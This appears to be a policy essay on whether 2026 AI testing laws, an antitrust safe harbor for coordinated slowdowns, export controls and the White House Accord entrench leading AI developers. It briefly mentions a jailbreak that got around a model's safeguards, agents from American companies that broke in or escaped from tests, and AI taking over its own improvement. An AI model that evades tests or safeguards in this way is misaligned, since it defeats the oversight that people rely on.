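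Computing is the facility that every AI developer needs. At the $2-an-hour chip price used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs a developer that rents its chips about $140 million. If a cloud company's own chips cost it only $1 an hour, it can train the same model for $70 million. That $70 million difference is three and a half times the $20 million a year assumed earlier for complying with a testing rule. The advantage shrinks if other customers are waiting for the chips, because the cloud company gives up $70 million in profit by using them itself, but it can still put its own model first in the queue.

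| Measure | What it could change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Who owns a company, or whether two companies may merge | The cost of training a frontier model |
| Separating cloud and model businesses | The cloud owner's reason to favor its own model | The price that other developers pay for chips |
| Public computing | Who can afford to train a model | Whether that model is safe |
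| Dangerous-capability evaluation | What people know about a model's dangers | Ownership and access to computing |

Separating cloud providers from model developers would hurt Google most, because it is both. Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit, because they rent much of their computing.

People also disagree about how badly the market needs such remedies. Some call AI a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They point out that a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, and that a company with more users can collect more data and improve its model. Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe and reject this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are right, new developers may catch up without a break-up, although a cloud company could still treat them unfairly.

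Testing requirements have not kept structural remedies out of the legislation examined so far. SB 1047 would have created both testing procedures and a public computing cluster, and SB 53 kept the plan for the cluster but dropped the audits. Planning a cluster is a much smaller step than breaking up a company, but it is the remedy that would most help a start-up short of chips.

### The companies' case for an antitrust exemption

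In 2026, the argument about structure became a dispute over whether to loosen antitrust law for the sake of safety. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow down so that safety work could catch up. Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Mills quotes his request that the government mediate or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

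Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking America's Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case of 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe structures.

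The companies want an agreement because slowing down alone is expensive. In an invented example, two companies each earn $10 billion if they stay level. A company that races while the other slows takes $4 billion from it, and each company that races costs both of them $0.5 billion in expected accidents.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5.5, B earns 13.5 |
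| A races | A earns 13.5, B earns 5.5 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $9 billion, though both would prefer to slow down together and earn $10 billion. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce it, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies.

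A price-fixing cartel has the same incentives. Each member would earn more by undercutting the others, but all of them do better if nobody does. We therefore can't tell from the companies' wish for an agreement whether it would protect the public or only themselves. Cartels often fail because members cheat in secret, but evaluators inside each company could detect cheating. Amodei describes such evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They would be as useful for policing an agreement that mainly protected the leaders as for enforcing a safety agreement. Such policing is a more plausible route from testing to entrenchment than the cost of the tests.

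### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

In July, two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill containing an exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House version with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. The summary in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, focuses on Chinese companies that copy American models by training on their answers. According to the summary, developers notice these attacks first, but legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together.

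Besides letting companies share warnings about China, the bill would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, release or testing of AI, if the only purpose was to reduce listed security risks. Those risks include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and describe the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

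If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for the required purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall. These are serious limits, and an agreement to fix prices would almost certainly fail the purpose test.

Two details weaken them. The sponsors' press release, published by Capitol Releases, describes a "narrowly tailored" safe harbor that preserves existing protections against price-fixing and monopolization. But in the bill's text, the explicit ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets covers only information sharing, not agreements to slow down. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, so a start-up harmed by an agreement that broke the rules could still sue but might never learn that the agreement existed.

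### The objections and a narrower alternative

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They argue in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) that companies can hold safety talks under another structure. The law professor Zephyr Teachout goes further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), arguing that companies don't need to collude to share safety information and that a cartel would escape the pressure that lawsuits put on each of its members. She wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law, so that capturing one federal agency would not stop all enforcement.

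Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, replied to Amodei in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. According to Mills, the proposals looked to him like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies "define the rules and safety standards". The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported that he also objected to leaving safety to a small group of Silicon Valley companies. Gomez has an obvious interest, since Cohere competes with those companies. But an agreement among the leaders would also be most likely to hurt smaller competitors like Cohere.

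His worry about who writes the standards had a factual basis. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, shared protocols for reporting incidents, and international standards developed under US leadership. Common measurements might help a small developer by letting it run one set of tests for several countries, but they would hurt it if the three companies chose tests that suited only their own systems.

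Trump administration officials were also critical. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are less contradictory than he implied, since a company afraid of being overtaken could want either one to restrain its competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging". According to that article, the companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for conversations.

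For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether companies needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed the narrower step of guidance from the antitrust agencies, though the Chamber did not say how many people replied. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One contributor recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

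Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, reporting attacks and developing common evaluations. It would help much less with an agreement to slow down, because a business review letter does not stop a state or a competitor from suing. If a slowdown is worth having, a legislature can impose it. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying the law, and those it hurt could at least challenge it.

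Amodei has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include testing, auditing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would make much of the exemption unnecessary. It could still preserve the leaders' positions if it held all developers to the same pace, so a fair version would have to let those behind the frontier catch up.

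### Whether more competitors would make AI less safe

If competition makes companies careless, a remedy that creates more competitors could make a disaster more likely. Suppose each developer has the same independent chance, p, of releasing a catastrophic model in a given year. With n developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent, the chance is about 6 percent with three developers and 11 percent with six. Doubling the number of developers would leave the overall chance unchanged only if each developer's risk fell to about 1 percent. Each developer's risk might rise instead, since a company with five rivals has more reason to hurry than one with two.

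Karpf (2026), who shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a handful of companies are already racing for customers and investors, and that Anthropic is winning. Concentration has not prevented the race. That weakens the case for protecting incumbents in the name of safety, though it doesn't show that six companies would be as safe as three.

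Teachout argues that liability would make recklessness unprofitable for every company, because investors will not fund products with a high risk of lawsuits. Liability works less well for a start-up that could never pay for a catastrophe. Narechania and Sitaraman would rely more on rules set in advance. Under the formula, if those rules cut each developer's risk to 0.5 percent, six regulated developers would have a combined risk of about 3 percent, which is lower than that of three unregulated ones. Three regulated developers would be safer still, so the case for adding competitors has to rest on other benefits, such as lower prices and less political power for each company.

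The danger also depends on the remedy. Separating Google's cloud from its model business would not by itself create another developer, and blocking a merger would only keep the number of developers from falling. Public computing is riskier because its purpose is to help more people train powerful models. Many of them would earn less than $500 million a year, the threshold for the main duties in California and New York, so the public computing center would have to require safety tests before giving them access to its chips.

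## What the testing regimes of 2026 have done to incumbents and rivals

If testing regimes entrench incumbents, we should see fewer newcomers training powerful models and more existing rivals closing or selling themselves. Testing would delay small companies' releases more than large companies' releases. The leaders' share of sales would grow, and compliance would take up a larger share of their rivals' budgets than of their own. Each of these changes counts as evidence only if it would not have happened without the regime.

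### Separating the tests from the chips

Computing costs make that comparison difficult, because they concentrate the market with or without tests. Suppose the cost of a frontier training run rises in a year from $500 million to $1 billion, and a new testing rule adds $20 million. A start-up that gives up at that point would almost certainly have done so without the rule, since the tests account for only about 4 percent of its $520 million in extra costs.

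Researchers could try to remove the effect of computing by looking at a similar market that the rule does not cover:

effect of the rule ≈ change in leaders' share with the rule − change in leaders' share without it

In an invented example, the three largest developers' share of frontier sales rises from 70 to 78 percent, while the three largest sellers of small, untested models increase their share of that market from 50 to 55 percent. The 3-point difference is an estimate of the testing rule's effect. This is probably too high, because small models need far fewer chips, so rising computing prices hurt their makers less than they hurt frontier developers. Johnson and colleagues could study the GDPR's effect much more easily because they could watch 27,000 websites change suppliers within a week. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and most of the testing rules are months old.

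Some 2026 figures on younger AI developers are hard to interpret. According to WIRED, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars, so their investors evidently do not think testing laws have closed the market. But raising money is an early stage of entry, and the three companies' revenue is still far below Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The incumbents' valuations have risen too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic's September prospectus laid out a path to more than twice its June valuation. Rapidly improving models would explain this just as well as any benefit from regulation would. The rise also came after the government had taken Anthropic's two best models off the market for almost three weeks.

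### The June order and the models that went offline

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory license.

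The order has no revenue condition, so it would cover a start-up that built an exceptional hacking model. The start-up could not look up the threshold, because it is classified. A large company with security-cleared staff and regular contacts at the NSA would find it easier to learn what the threshold is. But 30 days of government access need not delay a release if the developer is still running its own tests.

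Industry had some influence on the length of the wait. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says a May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. This is a modest sign of corrosive capture but weak evidence of an entry barrier, because a shorter wait helps a newcomer with one model at least as much as it helps Google.

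Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls. Its June 12 directive barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and added that other public models could find them too. Anthropic lost its models, so its account deserves some caution.

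Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. If such testing protected incumbents from the government, it should have protected Anthropic here.

The models were offline for 19 days. Suppose Anthropic earns $30 billion a year, like the incumbent in the earlier example, and a tenth of that comes from these two models. Anthropic would have lost about $156 million in sales, nearly eight times the assumed $20 million cost of a year of testing. The real loss may have been larger if some customers moved to OpenAI and stayed there. It may also have been smaller, since customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, whereas a start-up with a single model would have had nothing to sell while it was offline.

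On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

| Measure | Who bore the direct cost | Who could gain |
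|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic, its customers and its foreign employees | OpenAI, Google and other sellers of capable models |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | OpenAI and customers outside the chosen group | The chosen partners, and Anthropic once its models returned |
| Early government access | Developers of covered models | Partners chosen for early access |

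The heaviest burdens therefore fell on incumbents, and first on the company in which Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt had invested. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that investor-donors funded the regime to protect their shares. But each time, the most likely beneficiary was another incumbent. A business that lost access to Fable in June would probably have switched to GPT-5.5 before trying a start-up it had never used. Such episodes can shift sales among the leaders without improving newcomers' chances.

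Early access could also entrench companies that don't develop frontier models. A trusted partner can fix its software and build products before its competitors can use the model. If officials choose partners like those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which included Apple and Microsoft, most of this advantage will go to companies that are already large.

By late June, some in the technology industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). This suggests a motive critics seldom consider for supporting testing laws. A published statute with a right of appeal would protect an incumbent from the government, whatever the law's effect on rivals. Anthropic's June 12 statement fits this motive, since the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only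 through a clear process set out in law.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps now work together like a license requirement for frontier models in the United States, though no single step created one. In his account, the order set up a voluntary process, and the export controls showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government. OpenAI then held back its next model on request and waited for approval.

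*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by June 26. But there are only two cases, and OpenAI agreed to the delay, though refusing would have looked risky two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown. An article in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department avoided that obstacle by relying on export controls.

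The amount of discretion officials have matters a great deal for competition. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps from a company in which his family had invested. His example is hypothetical, but the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration has tried to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". Discretion helps the companies that officials like, which could include a well-connected start-up. Over several years, though, large companies are better able to pay for lobbyists and survive a bad month.

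The secrecy around the administration's voluntary framework makes this worse. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In September, a coalition asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

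The order told officials to design the framework with AI developers, so the companies that took part know much of what it requires, while newcomers cannot look it up. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. The unpublished framework is the feature of the American regime most likely to favor incumbents. Publishing it would remove much of that advantage while keeping all the tests.

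### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord is under 400 words long (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

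The White House announced deadlines later, after a meeting on December 3. Each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and set out a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, but the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract with an auditor by December 31.

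For companies of this size, the burden is slight. If the audit costs $5 million a year and the profit margin is 40 percent, the president's endorsement needs to bring in $12.5 million of extra sales to cover it. That is a negligible share of Google's revenue but about 2 percent of revenue for the $600 million challenger in the earlier example. The approval that comes with signing is probably worth more than signing costs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came close to making this case at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

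A mark of approval keeps rivals out only if they cannot get it and customers care about it. Microsoft and Amazon, neither of them a small rival, attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Cohere, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese developers are also outside the accord. Staying out has done them little harm so far, because the accord gives its signatories no legal privilege. That would change if government buyers or insurers began to ask for an accord-style audit. The six companies could also book up the few qualified evaluators before anyone else needs them.

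The signatories' control over standards is a more serious concern. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the accord adds that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If Congress wrote those steps into law after the six signatories had settled the details, smaller developers would have to follow rules written by their largest competitors.

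*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before, and according to other reports, he drafted it. This fits Stigler's account of regulation and supports the view that incumbents shape voluntary frameworks to suit themselves. It offers little support for the argument about donors, because the reported author runs one of the tested companies and needed no foundation to reach the president.

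The accord also fits the substitution version of the argument better than the cost version. Basu describes it as formal self-regulation in response to a run of alarming safety failures. David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord does not cover hiring discrimination or chatbots' effects on children. WIRED observes that frontier companies have run no campaign on job losses, data centers or children comparable to Anthropic's push for state laws on catastrophic risk. An Anthropic official said, however, that the company was already discussing such issues with states.

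Still, the accord could have displaced stricter rules only if such rules were achievable. Trump had called talk of AI's dangers a hoax, so he was unlikely to have signed a binding testing law that month. His AI task force formally began work at a meeting on October 15, with 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. If members of Congress cite the accord as a reason to reject the FRONTIER Act, critics will have a much better case.

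### Open-weight rivals

The June order does not mention open weights. Its process suits a company that releases a model in stages, first to officials, then to partners and finally to customers. An open-weight developer usually skips the partner stage. A Chinese developer has no reason to offer the NSA early access, and the voluntary framework does not require it to.

As a result, the American regime has so far slowed American companies but not their Chinese competitors. RANE warned in June that the restrictions might help those competitors win. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the best American ones. If the gap were six months, an extra 30-day wait on every American release would cut it to five, weakening the incumbents rather than entrenching them.

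American open-weight developers are in a more awkward position. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic can do that at some expense, but a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot, so a directive like the one of June 12 would amount to a ban on publishing the model. If the government made such directives routine, they would favor closed models far more than any test has.

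The government would have trouble going that far. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. Khawam (2026) thinks, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

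Critics suspect that the incumbents would like Chinese models banned. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. WIRED reports that Anthropic complained to the government in June that Alibaba had used answers from Anthropic's models to train competing ones, a technique called distillation. Some AI researchers saw the complaint as a step toward getting Chinese open-weight models banned, which could send thousands of American businesses to Anthropic.

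Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that the company had not singled out open-source models in any state law it endorsed, and that a model's capabilities are what matter. This only partly answers the accusation, because the complaint about Alibaba went to the federal government. The timing of the 2026 warnings is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since Amodei was worrying about superintelligence long before Chinese models threatened Anthropic's sales, and the warnings also followed a series of break-ins by American companies' own agents. If Anthropic pressed for a ban on all Chinese weights, including those of models too weak to be dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence.

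### Whom European enforcement reaches

The European Union's testing duties apply to more companies. They have no revenue condition, and by September the European Commission had sent questions to at least five times as many companies as had signed the accord.

Google can easily answer a questionnaire, but doing so might occupy a start-up's only lawyer for weeks. Broad, shallow enforcement of this kind is therefore the most likely to burden small companies. Restricting or recalling a model would burden its developer far more. If the Commission starts with the companies whose agents escaped from tests, incumbents will bear the heaviest burden, as they did in the United States in June.

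### How the cases sort

| Reading | Cases | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fits entrenchment | The unpublished federal framework; the signatories' role in setting standards | Insiders know or write rules that newcomers will have to follow |
| Cuts against it | Export controls on Anthropic; the limited release of GPT-5.6; Chinese open-weight models outside the regime | The delays fell on incumbents, while some of their rivals kept selling |
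| Too recent to read | The accord's audits; EU enforcement; the state testing laws | Few companies have yet borne the main costs |

The cases in the first row show how incumbents could gain, but nobody has yet shown that a rival lost customers or gave up because of them. The delays in the second row did happen, but they lasted 19 and 12 days, which is too short to tell us much about who will lead the market in five years. Neither American delay came from a statute requiring every frontier developer to pass a test, which is the kind of regime the cost version of the argument is about.

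Some of the missing evidence should become available on a known schedule. The accord's auditors should be in place by the end of December, and their appointment will show whether the six companies chose the same few evaluators. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, when a developer that has just grown large enough to need one will learn how long it must wait and how much it must pay.
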